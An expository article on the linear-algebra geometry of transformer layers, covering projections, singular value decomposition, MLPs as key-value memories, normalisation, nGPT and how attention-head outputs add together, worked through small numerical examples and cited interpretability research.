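# The geometry of transformer layers: projections, sums of subspaces and attention as weighted averaging

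## Vectors, dot products and the parts of a transformer layer

A transformer is a neural network that turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment, and revises those vectors layer by layer to predict the next word. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation. In *Transformers*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call it the standard architecture for large language models.

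Most of the arithmetic inside a transformer is multiplying vectors by matrices, adding vectors and averaging them. All of these operations can be described geometrically, and researchers who try to explain trained models rely heavily on such descriptions. For example, they say that a direction stands for "plural", or that a layer copies information from one subspace to another. Some of these statements are exact mathematics, and others are guesses about one particular network. Telling them apart requires a little vector geometry and an overview of the layer's parts.

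### Vectors, shadows and matrices

A vector is a list of numbers. The vector x = (2, 1) has two entries, so we can draw it as an arrow from the origin to the point two units right and one unit up. By Pythagoras' theorem, its length is √(2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.24. We add two vectors entry by entry, which is the same as laying their arrows end to end.

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For x = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), x · w = 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. The dot product also equals the length of x times the length of w times the cosine of the angle between them, so here 3 = √5 × √2 × cos θ. The cosine is therefore about 0.95 and the angle about 18 degrees. Perpendicular vectors, such as (1, −1) and (1, 1), have a dot product of zero, and vectors more than 90 degrees apart have a negative dot product.

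The scalar projection of x on w is the signed length of the shadow that x casts on the line through w when light falls at right angles to that line. It equals the dot product divided by the length of w, so here it is 3/√2, or about 2.12. The projection and the dot product are equal only when w has length one or when both quantities are zero. Doubling w to (2, 2) raises the dot product to 6 but doesn't change the projection. Learned weight vectors need not have length one, so a large dot product in a trained network may reflect a long weight vector more than a close match in direction.

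The orthogonal projection onto the line through the origin along w sends x = (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), the nearest point on the line. The remainder, (0.5, −0.5), is perpendicular to w. Projecting (1.5, 1.5) again leaves it unchanged.

A subspace is a flat set that contains the origin, such as the line through the origin and (1, 1). The parallel line through (0, 1) and (1, 2) is not a subspace because it misses the origin. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a subspace can have hundreds of dimensions.

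A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each entry of the output is the dot product of one row with the input. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) turns x = (2, 1) into (3, 1). Its outputs can fill the whole plane, so its rank, the number of independent directions in the output, is two. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) turns both x and (3, 0) into (3, 6). Its outputs all lie on the line through the origin and (1, 2), so its rank is one, and no later step can recover the input from (3, 6).

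Machine-learning texts use "projection" for almost any multiplication by a matrix, including the ones inside attention. In the strict sense, applying a projection a second time changes nothing. The rank-one matrix above is a projection only in the loose sense, because a second application sends (3, 6) to (9, 18).

### One token's route through the model

Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a competent language model should score "are" above "is" as the next word, although the nearest noun is singular. The model described here is decoder-only, meaning it predicts text from left to right and each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Most of the sizes below come from IBM's *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026), the model card of an open model with 40 layers and about eight billion weights.

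A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. APXML's *Granite 4.2 8B*, a third-party listing, lists a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens. The embedding matrix W_E has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the column for "cabinet", which is a vector of 4,096 numbers. At this stage the vector is the same in every sentence that contains the token.

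This vector is the start of the residual stream at its position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. O'Connor (2025), in *Transformers (II)*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the textbook equations for one layer. In condensed form, for the vector x at one position, they are:

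a = x + Attention(Norm(x), normalised vectors at the earlier positions)

h = a + MLP(Norm(a))

The result h has 4,096 entries, like x, so the next layer can take it as input. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size without changing its number of entries.

Attention is the only part of the layer that uses information from other positions. Granite has 32 attention heads per layer, which work in parallel. In each head, the matrix W_Q turns the normalised vector at "cabinet" into a query of 128 numbers. W_K and W_V turn the normalised vector at every available position, including "cabinet", into a key and a value, each of 128 numbers. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights. Finally, W_O turns the 128-number average into a vector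 of 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to the stream at "cabinet". If a head gives "keys" a large weight and the value vector there carries information about plurality, this step adds that information at the position where the model has to predict "is" or "are".

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) processes each position separately. In the original 2017 design, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces negative entries with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original number of entries. Without the middle step, the two matrices would be equivalent to one. Granite's MLP expands each vector from 4,096 entries to 12,800 and back, using a variant called SwiGLU that has three matrices instead of two. Each Granite layer has roughly 157 million weights in the MLP and 42 million in attention. So about four fifths of a layer's weights are in the MLP,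 although most of the geometric explanation concerns attention. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they call their limited progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work.

The model normalises the output of the fortieth layer once more, then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of the final vector with the row for "are" is the score, or logit, of "are". Softmax turns the 100,352 scores into probabilities. By this point, what the vector at "cabinet" represents has changed. According to the textbook pages in O'Connor, the stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually represents the following token near the top.

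Real models depart from this outline in many ways. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) covers models in current use that replace the single MLP with a set of "experts", only a few of which run for each token, and others that restrict some attention layers to a sliding window of recent tokens. Some models depart further by replacing most of their attention layers. Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* describes an NVIDIA model from December 2025 with 23 recurrent layers of a type called Mamba-2, 23 expert layers and only six attention layers, so the picture of attention as averaging covers a small part of it.

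Smaller changes often don't change the geometry. For example, an earlier Granite model of the same width and depth multiplies each layer's output by 0.22 before adding it to the stream, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. We can absorb that constant into the output matrices, so the stream is still a plain sum.

### Notation

d_model is the number of entries in a residual-stream vector, and d_head is the number in a query, key or value. The table gives the shape of each matrix, rows first, for Granite and Pythia-70m. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the sizes for Pythia-70m, a six-layer research model.

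| Symbol | Role | Shape | Granite-4.2-8B | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | token to vector | d_model × vocabulary | 4,096 × 100,352 | 512 × 50,304 |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | vector to query, key, value (one head) | d_head × d_model | 128 × 4,096 | 64 × 512 |
| W_O | averaged value to stream (one head) | d_model × d_head | 4,096 × 128 | 512 × 64 |
| W_U | vector to scores | vocabulary × d_model | 100,352 × 4,096 | 50,304 × 512 |

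In Granite, each group of four heads shares one W_K and one W_V, so a layer has 32 query matrices but only eight key matrices and eight value matrices.

These shapes assume that vectors are columns and that matrices stand to their left, as in q = W_Q x. Much of the literature writes vectors as rows and puts the matrix on the right. Shen (2026), in *Lecture 9*, uses a toy model with d_model = 6 and two heads of size 3, and lists the query matrix as 6 × 3, which is 3 × 6 in column notation. The superscript ᵀ denotes the transpose, which swaps rows and columns, so the dot product q · k can be written as qᵀk. Substituting q = W_Q x and k = W_K y shows that a head's score for two positions with normalised vectors x and y is xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y, up to a scaling constant.

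W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V are both d_model × d_model matrices, but their rank is at most d_head because each maps its input through a vector of length d_head. In Granite, one head can therefore read at most 128 independent directions out of 4,096 and add its output along at most 128.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. A model could store a feature in a single entry of the vector. MIT's *Transformers*, a textbook chapter on vision models, describes a hypothetical vector in which one entry counts animal heads and a few others hold colour.

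However, nothing in the residual stream favours such an arrangement. If we rotate x = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1) by a quarter turn, they become (−1, 2) and (−1, 1). Every entry of x changes, but the dot product is still 3. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. (They set normalisation aside, but the claim also holds with Granite's version once the learned scales of that step are multiplied into the neighbouring matrices.) Researchers therefore usually look for features along directions, which may involve all the entries. If the direction (1, 1) stood for "plural", the scalar projection of 2.12 would be the amount of plurality in x.

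A vector can also represent more features than it has entries if each feature is a direction. A plane holds only two mutually perpendicular directions, and a 512-dimensional space holds only 512. But the tables in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* describe a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary with room for 16,384 features in the 512-number output of one attention layer. If a model uses that many, most of their directions must overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Geometry alone cannot show whether a trained network does this.

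### Four kinds of support

Some claims about transformers are identities, which means they follow from the definitions and hold for any weights, trained or random. No experiment could overturn them, and they don't show what a particular model has learned. For instance, Elhage and colleagues show that joining the outputs of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large matrix gives the same result as multiplying each head's output by its own W_O and adding the products.

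A theorem may need assumptions that real models break. For example, suppose a model has no layers, so the embedding goes straight to the unembedding and the product W_U W_E gives the scores. The model has access only to the current token, so the best it can do is match how often each token follows each other token. If training succeeds, the product will approximate a table of the logarithms of those frequencies. It can only approximate the table because its rank is at most d_model. Every larger transformer contains the same product, but the conclusion no longer follows because other parts of the model take over some of the prediction. Elhage and colleagues say only that the term often seems to help with pairs that general grammar does not cover, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

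That last remark is an observation, a report of what someone found in trained weights or activations. A more geometric observation concerns single neurons, the units of an MLP. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights and, if it is active, adds a multiple of its output weights to the stream. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose the input weights are the unit vector along (1, 1) and the output weights are its exact opposite. If the stream is x = (2, 1), the dot product is 2.12 and the neuron adds (−1.5, −1.5), leaving (0.5, −0.5), which has no component along (1, 1). Elhage and colleagues suggest that these neurons may clear space for later layers, and that the deletion might happen only under certain conditions. The weights are consistent with this purpose but don't establish it.

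Probing is also an observational method. Stanford (2025), in a guest lecture on interpretability, gives the steps: pick a concept, collect labelled inputs, train a classifier on the model's internal vectors, and measure its accuracy on held-out inputs. If a probe predicts "plural" from the vector at "cabinet" with high accuracy, the vector contains that information, but the model might never use it. Minneker (2026), in *Interpretability*, therefore distinguishes the representational evidence that probes supply from causal evidence.

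Causal evidence requires changing something inside the model and observing the effect on the output. A researcher could remove the component of the stream along the supposed plural direction, or copy in the vector from a run on "The key to the cabinet" (called patching), and then compare the scores of "are" and "is". If the lead of "are" shrinks, something in the edited vector mattered for that prompt. Interventions can also mislead. The edited vector may be unlike any the model normally produces, in which case the output may change because the edit broke something unrelated. If the output does not change, a second copy of the information may have survived at another position. Removing a component of the same size along a random direction is a useful control for the first problem, but it does not address the second.

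## How a matrix–vector product measures an input along weight directions

We can organise the arithmetic of a matrix–vector product Wx in several exactly equivalent ways, each of which gives a different picture of what the matrix does to x. The running example is the matrix W with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), applied to x = (2, 1).

### Rows, columns and perpendicular directions

The most familiar way to compute Wx is row by row. The first row gives (1, 0) · (2, 1) = 2 and the second gives (1, 1) · (2, 1) = 3, so Wx = (2, 3). Each entry measures x along the direction of one row, scaled by that row's length.

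We get the same answer from the columns of W, which are (1, 1) and (0, 1). Each entry of x multiplies the matching column, and adding the results gives 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 3). So the output is a combination of the columns for any input.

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, does not depend on the axes at either end. It expresses any matrix as a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are mutually perpendicular vectors of length one, and so are the u's. The σ's, called singular values, are never negative. Each term takes the dot product of x with its v, multiplies it by its σ, and scales its u by the result.

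To find the singular values of the example, multiply Wᵀ by W, which gives the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). This matrix merely stretches vectors in two special directions. The stretching factors, its eigenvalues, solve λ² − 3λ + 1 = 0, so they are about 2.618 and 0.382. Their square roots are the singular values of W, about 1.618 and 0.618. The whole calculation for x = (2, 1) then looks like this:

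| Measure x along v | Result | Stretch by σ | Write along u | Contribution to Wx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.53) | 2.227 | 1.618 | (0.53, 0.85) | (1.89, 3.07) |
| (0.53, −0.85) | 0.201 | 0.618 | (0.85, −0.53) | (0.11, −0.07) |

The contributions add up to (2, 3). Because the v's are perpendicular, the squares of the two measurements add up to 5, the squared length of x. The singular values also limit how much W can stretch or shrink an input, so an input of length one comes out with a length between 0.618 and 1.618.

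All of these methods split W into rank-one matrices, each of which measures the input along one direction and adds a multiple of another direction to the output. The row method measures along the rows of W and adds along the output axes, while the column method measures along the input axes and adds along the columns of W. Interpretability researchers call the measuring step reading and the adding step writing, which is convenient as long as the terms mean only a dot product and an addition.

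Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, applies the SVD to W_O W_V, the matrix that determines what an attention head adds to the stream. In column notation, the v's are the directions along which the head measures a token's vector, and the u's are the directions it can add. (Molina treats vectors as rows, which swaps the two sides.) The matrix has rank at most d_head, so at most d_head of these measurements have any effect. Molina builds on a 2022 finding by Millidge and Black that, in particular trained models, the output directions often have recognisable meanings when translated into vocabulary tokens. The SVD produces perpendicular directions for any matrix, but training does not require a model to keep its features perpendicular.

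### When a matrix is a projection

Writers describing pictures like these tend to use the word "projection", usually in its loose sense. McCormick's *Reading and Writing with Projections* describes transformers as storing and retrieving data along feature directions "via projections". In its example, a model stores a bass setting of 0.8 and a volume setting of 0.5 by adding 0.8 times one direction to 0.5 times another, and retrieves each setting with a dot product. The directions, (0.94, 0.34) and (−0.36, 0.93), are about 91 degrees apart, so each dot product picks up a little of the other setting and the retrieved values are slightly off, at 0.79 and 0.49.

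The rows of W are only 45 degrees apart, so they overlap much more. The orthogonal projection of x = (2, 1) onto the line along (1, 0) is (2, 0), and onto the line along (1, 1) it is (1.5, 1.5). These add up to (3.5, 1.5), not to x, because the two projections share part of x. With the perpendicular rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), the projections would be (0.5, −0.5) and (1.5, 1.5), which do add up to (2, 1).

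Overlapping rows don't necessarily lose information. From the output (2, 3), we can recover the first entry of x as 2 and the second as 3 − 2 = 1. This requires the inverse of W, because adding up the projections of x onto the rows doesn't give x back when the rows overlap.

The matrix that projects onto the line along w is

P = wwᵀ / |w|²

For w = (1, 1), wwᵀ is a grid of ones and |w|² = 2, so every entry of P is ½ and Px = (1.5, 1.5). Squaring P gives w(wᵀw)wᵀ / |w|⁴, which simplifies to P because wᵀw = |w|². A matrix is a projection in the strict sense if it equals its own square, and an orthogonal projection must also equal its own transpose. The matrix whose rows are both (1, 0) equals its square but not its transpose. It sends x = (2, 1) to (2, 2), which is on the diagonal line but is not the point on that line nearest to x.

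Most weight matrices fail even the first condition, P² = P. Granite's W_Q is not square, so we can't apply it twice. A square matrix with an inverse satisfies the condition only if it is the identity, because multiplying both sides by the inverse gives P = I. The example W has an inverse and is not the identity, so it fails, and its square has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1).

W_O W_V is a more promising candidate for a projection because it is square and has no inverse. Its square is W_O(W_V W_O)W_V. If both factors have full rank, this equals W_O W_V exactly when W_V W_O, which is 128 × 128 in Granite, is the identity. Training doesn't impose this condition. A head could still come close to meeting it, but only checking the weights would show whether it does.

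### What an MLP measures and adds

An MLP uses the rows of one matrix and the columns of another. Let kᵢ be the i-th row of the first matrix, bᵢ a learned constant called a bias, φ the nonlinear function, and vᵢ the i-th column of the second matrix. Then

MLP(x) = φ(k₁ · x + b₁) v₁ + φ(k₂ · x + b₂) v₂ + … + b_out

Suppose the first matrix is W, so the dot products for x = (2, 1) are 2 and 3. With biases of −3 and −1, they become −1 and 2. The original design's nonlinear function, called ReLU, turns these into 0 and 2. The first neuron therefore contributes nothing. If the column for the second neuron is (−1, 1) and b_out is zero, the MLP's output is (−2, 2), and the stream changes from (2, 1) to (0, 3). (This leaves out the normalisation before the MLP.)

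The bias sets the threshold at which a neuron becomes active. The second neuron is active when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, which is one side of a line in the plane, and its activation grows in proportion to the distance from that line. In 4,096 dimensions, the boundary is a 4,095-dimensional hyperplane. For all inputs that activate the same neurons, a ReLU MLP multiplies the input by the same matrix, the sum of vᵢkᵢᵀ over the active neurons, and adds the same constant.

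Granite's SwiGLU variant takes two dot products for each neuron. It passes the first through a smooth function similar to ReLU and multiplies the result by the second. Each neuron therefore has two read directions and one write direction. The second dot product can be negative, so the same neuron can add its write direction for one input and subtract it for another.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues gave the formula an influential interpretation. They call the rows of the first matrix keys and the columns of the second values, so that each neuron is one stored memory. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer had already pointed out the algebra. Geva and colleagues added the conjecture that each key detects a pattern in the preceding text and its value represents the distribution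 of tokens that tend to follow.

The evidence came from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Molina recounts that human experts looked at the training examples that activated each key most strongly and found grammatical or topical patterns in them. In later experiments, researchers edited values to suppress toxic language, which is causal evidence that at least some values affect the output in the expected way. The examples with the highest activations are weaker evidence, because a neuron may also respond moderately to many unrelated texts.

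The analogy with memory is also inexact. Geva and colleagues note that key–value memories in earlier neural networks used softmax, so their coefficients summed to one. An MLP doesn't apply softmax to its coefficients, so its output is a sum rather than an average, and the output vector can become very long if many neurons are active.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a simplified model in which the memory account can hold by construction. A single matrix replaces the MLP, with one rank-one term for each pair of tokens. The term for "Barack" followed by "Obama" measures the input along the embedding of "Barack" and adds the output vector of "Obama", multiplied by the logarithm of how often "Obama" follows "Barack". If the embeddings are nearly perpendicular, the embedding of "Barack" gives a large dot product only in the terms for "Barack", so the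 output is close to a list of the log-frequencies of the tokens that can follow "Barack".

Later researchers have disagreed about whether trained MLPs are like this. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the neurons with the features of learned dictionaries and reaches the favourable conclusion in its title. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start from the concern that neurons often do not correspond to single interpretable computations. Neurons are still a natural place to look because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden entry separately. This gives the hidden layer preferred axes, whereas the residual stream can be rotated freely. However, these axes need not have simple meanings.

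### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, which is a true orthogonal projection. It then divides by the entries' standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain, and usually adds a learned bias. For (2, 1, 0) the mean is 1, so the subtraction gives (1, 0, −1).

In matrix form, the subtraction is

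P = I − 11ᵀ/d

where **1** = (1, 1, …, 1) has d entries and I is the identity matrix. Since |**1**|² = d, this is the identity minus the projection onto the line along **1**. So P removes the component of the vector in that direction and keeps the rest. A second subtraction changes nothing, because the mean of (1, 0, −1) is already zero. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, described LayerNorm in this way, as a projection followed by a rescaling.

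The rescaling divides (1, 0, −1) by its standard deviation, about 0.82, to give (1.22, 0, −1.22). This vector has length √3, and one with d entries would have length √d. So before the gain is applied, every output lies just inside a sphere of radius √d, in the set of vectors perpendicular to **1**. It would lie exactly on the sphere if implementations didn't add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, as *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) points out.

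*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls the rescaling a radial projection. It moves a vector to the nearest point of the sphere, and repeating it has no further effect. However, a sphere is not a subspace, and the rescaling is not linear. Doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, whereas a matrix would double any nonzero output.

RMSNorm, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the de facto standard, does not subtract the mean. It divides (2, 1, 0) by the root mean square of its entries, about 1.29, to give (1.55, 0.77, 0), which again has length √3 but keeps the direction of the input. The two methods differ most for vectors with a large mean. For example, LayerNorm gives (7, 6, 5) the same output as (2, 1, 0), while RMSNorm turns it into (1.16, 0.99, 0.83), which is almost parallel to **1**.

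The gain then distorts the sphere into an ellipsoid, unless all the gains have the same absolute value. With LayerNorm, the gain can also undo the effect of the projection. Gains of (2, 1, 1) turn (1.22, 0, −1.22) into (2.45, 0, −1.22), whose entries no longer sum to zero.

Whether the missing projection matters depends on the angle between the residual stream and **1** before normalisation. At 90 degrees, the residual stream has no component along **1** to remove. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, measured this angle in seven models using a million tokens of Wikipedia text.

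| Model | Normalisation | Mean angle to **1** before normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.5° |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 89.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 89.5° |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 90.0° |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the subtraction is redundant when a trained model runs. This looks right on average for six of the seven models. The exception is GPT-2 XL, where the angle is 101.5 degrees and the component along **1** is about a fifth of the vector's length. Angles near 90 degrees are also expected by chance, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A random vector with 4,096 entries is typically within about a degree of perpendicular to **1**. The measurements therefore don't show that training pushed the stream away from this direction, and they can't show whether the subtraction helps during training, when the weights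 are still changing.

The gain has a more noticeable effect. In Llama-3-8B, Gupta and colleagues found an average angle of about 20 degrees between the residual stream and its normalised version before attention. RMSNorm without a gain does not change a vector's direction, so the learned gains cause all of this rotation.

None of these operations erases anything from the stream itself in models such as Granite, which normalise only the copy that each block receives.

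### Transformers that work with cosines

Even after RMSNorm, the entries of Wx are not cosines, because the rows of W can have any length. *nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "normalized Transformer" that rescales the vectors making up the weight matrices to length one after every training step and keeps the residual stream at length one. The dot product of the stream with a row is then the cosine of the angle between them.

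In the running example, the rows become (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and x becomes (0.89, 0.45). The output changes from (2, 3) to (0.89, 0.95). The second row still gives the larger output, but now only because its angle to x is 18 degrees, while the first row's is 27. In matrices that write to the stream, the columns have length one instead, so the outputs are weighted sums of unit vectors, not lists of cosines.

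nGPT separates direction from magnitude, but it still needs magnitude. If every logit were a cosine, and so lay between −1 and 1, a model with Granite's vocabulary could never give any token a probability above about 0.007 per cent. It would reach that limit only if that token scored 1 and every other token scored −1. Loshchilov and colleagues therefore multiply the logits by learned scales. The MLP needs a similar correction, because the cosine between random vectors in thousands of dimensions is so close to zero that the activation function would be nearly linear there.

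nGPT also moves the stream part of the way towards each block's output, instead of adding that output, and then rescales the result to length one. In models with half a billion and one billion weights, the learned step averaged 20 to 25 per cent of the way for attention and 32 to 37 per cent for the MLP. Each rescaling changes the size of all earlier contributions, so the stream is no longer a plain sum of block outputs.

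A matrix's condition number is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. For the example W, this ratio is 2.6. Loshchilov and colleagues also found that the attention matrices of their ordinary transformers had much higher condition numbers than those of nGPT, which suggests that the ordinary matrices use some of their available directions very little. Rescaling the ordinary weights after training only partly closed the gap.

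The training results are impressive but hard to attribute to the geometry. In the 2024 experiments, the reported number of training steps needed to reach the same loss fell by a factor of 4 to 20, though each step took 60 to 80 per cent longer at the longer text lengths. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) report a smaller gain at a larger scale. Their biggest model, which has 30 billion weights and mixes attention with Mamba-2 layers and experts, needed about half as many training tokens as the unnormalised version, with an overhead of about six per cent. But they also changed the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using cosines.

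Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, confirm that nGPT trains quickly but find that its best learning rate does not carry over when the model's width or the amount of training data changes. They propose a modified version to fix this.

Zhang and colleagues use the projection formula more directly, applying the matrix I − hhᵀ/|h|² to remove the component of each block's output along the current stream vector h. If h = (2, 1) and the block's output is (1, 1), the component along h is (1.2, 0.6) and the remainder is (−0.2, 0.4). The method adds a multiple of this remainder to h and then restores the original length, so each block can change the stream's direction but not its length. In tests on small GPT-style models, variants of this method reached lower validation losses than ordinary pre-normalised transformers at 24 and 36 layers.

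### Splitting a matrix into read–write pairs

The rows, the columns and the SVD give three different lists of read and write directions for the same W. Which list is most useful for explaining a model depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If W only ever received multiples of (1, 0) or of (0, 1), the column method would need just one rank-one term for each input, because the other term would be zero, while the SVD would need both. If the inputs were instead multiples of either v in the first table, the SVD would need one term and the column method two.

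Parameter decomposition learns a list of vector pairs u and v for each weight matrix so that the sum of the terms uvᵀ is close to the matrix. Unlike in the SVD, the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more pairs than the matrix has rows or columns. An earlier method used components that spanned every matrix in the model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these with rank-one pairs, mainly because the full-size components required too much computation.

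The 2026 version by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues selects the pairs by testing which ones the model can do without. A second network estimates which pairs are necessary at each position in the text, and training rewards short lists. Training also requires the model's predictions to be preserved when the other pairs are partly or wholly removed, in any combination. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to damage the predictions as much as possible. Varying the combinations matters because two pairs with opposite effects could look unnecessary if they were only ever removed together.

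Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They allowed up to 38,912 pairs across its 24 attention and MLP matrices. The model used 9,972 of these in total and an average of 205 at each position.

Those 205 pairs do not reproduce the model perfectly. The original model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.71. With all the pairs in place it was 2.72, but with only the necessary ones it rose to 2.94, about the same as the original model's loss after 12 per cent of its training. Removing the worst combinations of "unnecessary" pairs also changed the predictions. After 20 steps of searching for such a combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks would not be desirable,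 but given these figures, the word "unnecessary" cannot be taken entirely literally.

Individual pairs can still have clear effects. One pair from the second layer's query matrices had sizeable weights in several attention heads. Removing it greatly reduced attention from each token to the tokens just before it, while removing most other query pairs had little effect. This is causal evidence for a computation shared across heads.

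In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) choose the pairs differently. A feature learned from the model's activations switches each pair on or off. They check training against the output of the matrix itself instead of the model's final predictions. They compared their method with Bushnaq's on one matrix from each of three models. In their test, a language model is given five texts, four of which activate a pair, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. On an attention output matrix from Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights, their pairs scored 57 per cent and Bushnaq's scored 22 per cent. On the much smaller GPT-2, the scores were 68 and 37 per cent.

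Cao and colleagues also removed the pairs that most affected a chosen feature. In Qwen, this changed the chosen feature relative to other features 6.7 times as much as removing random pairs did. For the older method, the figure was 0.9. Cao and colleagues developed the newer method and ran these comparisons themselves, and one matrix per model is a small sample. The two methods also have different aims, because the newer one leaves out the older one's penalties on the parameters and on removal. Its pairs therefore have to imitate what a matrix does to typical inputs but need not add up to the matrix.

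## Why joining head outputs amounts to adding them

Most code joins the averaged values from all of a layer's heads and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. This is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the outputs.

### The block identity

Suppose a layer has two heads with d_head = 1, so each head's average is a single number, and d_model = 3. The averages are 2 and 3. One head writes along (1, 0, 1) and the other along (0, 1, 1), so these are the columns of the large output matrix. Its rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying each row by the joined vector (2, 3) gives (2, 3, 5). Working with the columns instead gives

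2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, 2) + (0, 3, 3) = (2, 3, 5)

Each column multiplies only one entry of the joined vector, so the weights of one head never meet the numbers of the other.

The same argument works for heads of any size. Let r₁, …, r_H be the averaged value vectors of H heads, and cut the large matrix into blocks B₁, …, B_H with d_head columns each. Each entry of the product is the dot product of a row with the joined vector. Splitting that dot product into the stretches that belong to each head gives

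[B₁ B₂ … B_H] (r₁, r₂, …, r_H) = B₁r₁ + B₂r₂ + … + B_H r_H

McCormick points out in *Patterns and Messages* that the separate terms never exist in the running code, because one large multiplication computes and adds them in a single step, which is faster on a graphics processor.

Multiplying every value vector by the output matrix B₁ and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then multiplying. McCormick calls the vector that each token contributes in this form, W_O W_V x, a "message". For the sizes in Granite, computing messages with W_O and W_V merged into a single matrix would take about 16 million multiplications per token and head, compared with one million for the two thin matrices.

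The identity also holds for random weights, so it isn't evidence that trained heads perform separate functions. Elhage and colleagues warn that a head may have no effect on some pair of tokens because another head already performs the same function.

### What addition can lose

Now add a third head that writes along (1, 1, 2). If the three heads output 2, 3 and 0, the sum is still (2, 3, 5). But outputs of 1, 2 and 1 give

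(1, 0, 1) + (0, 2, 2) + (1, 1, 2) = (2, 3, 5)

The direction (1, 1, 2) is the sum of the other two, so raising the third output by 1 and lowering each of the others by 1 leaves the sum of the outputs unchanged. No later layer can distinguish these cases if it receives only the sum.

The write subspace of a head is the set of all vectors it can add, which is the span of the columns of its block. We can always recover each head's contribution from the sum if and only if the write subspaces are independent, meaning that vectors taken one from each subspace add up to zero only when they are all zero. If the subspaces are independent and two sets of contributions have the same sum, then the differences between them, taken head by head, add up to zero. Each difference lies in its head's write subspace, so every difference is zero and the two sets are the same. To recover the average r as well as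 the contribution Br, the columns of B must also be linearly independent.

We have to check the independence of all the heads together, not just in pairs. Any two of the three lines in the example meet only at the origin, but all three lie in one plane. Independent subspaces don't have to be perpendicular. The directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are 60 degrees apart, and with only those two heads we can still read the outputs 2 and 3 from the first two entries of the sum. Projecting the sum orthogonally onto the line along (1, 0, 1) would give 3.5 times that direction instead of 2, because the projection picks up part of the other head's contribution.

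Each of the 32 heads in a Granite layer writes to a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. If every subspace has the full 128, they can be independent only if together they fill the whole 4,096-dimensional space. The layer then adds the sum of the heads' outputs to a stream that may already have components in every direction, so exact recovery of each head's output is no longer guaranteed.

However, the condition covers every possible combination of outputs, and a trained model may produce only some of them. If only one of the three example heads were active at a time, the direction of the sum would show which one. Superposition relies on this kind of restriction on which outputs occur together.

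### Tokens plus positions

The original transformer adds a position vector p to each token embedding e, so that the same word gets a different vector in different places. This looks like a cruder choice than joining the two vectors, but the block identity shows how closely the operations are related. Hallam and Tseng (2026), in *Fusion Matters*, compare plain addition with joining the vectors and multiplying by a learned matrix W. If we split W into square blocks A and B, the second method gives

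W(e, p) = Ae + Bp

Addition is the special case in which both blocks are the identity matrix. For e = (2, 1) and p = (1, −1), it gives (3, 0).

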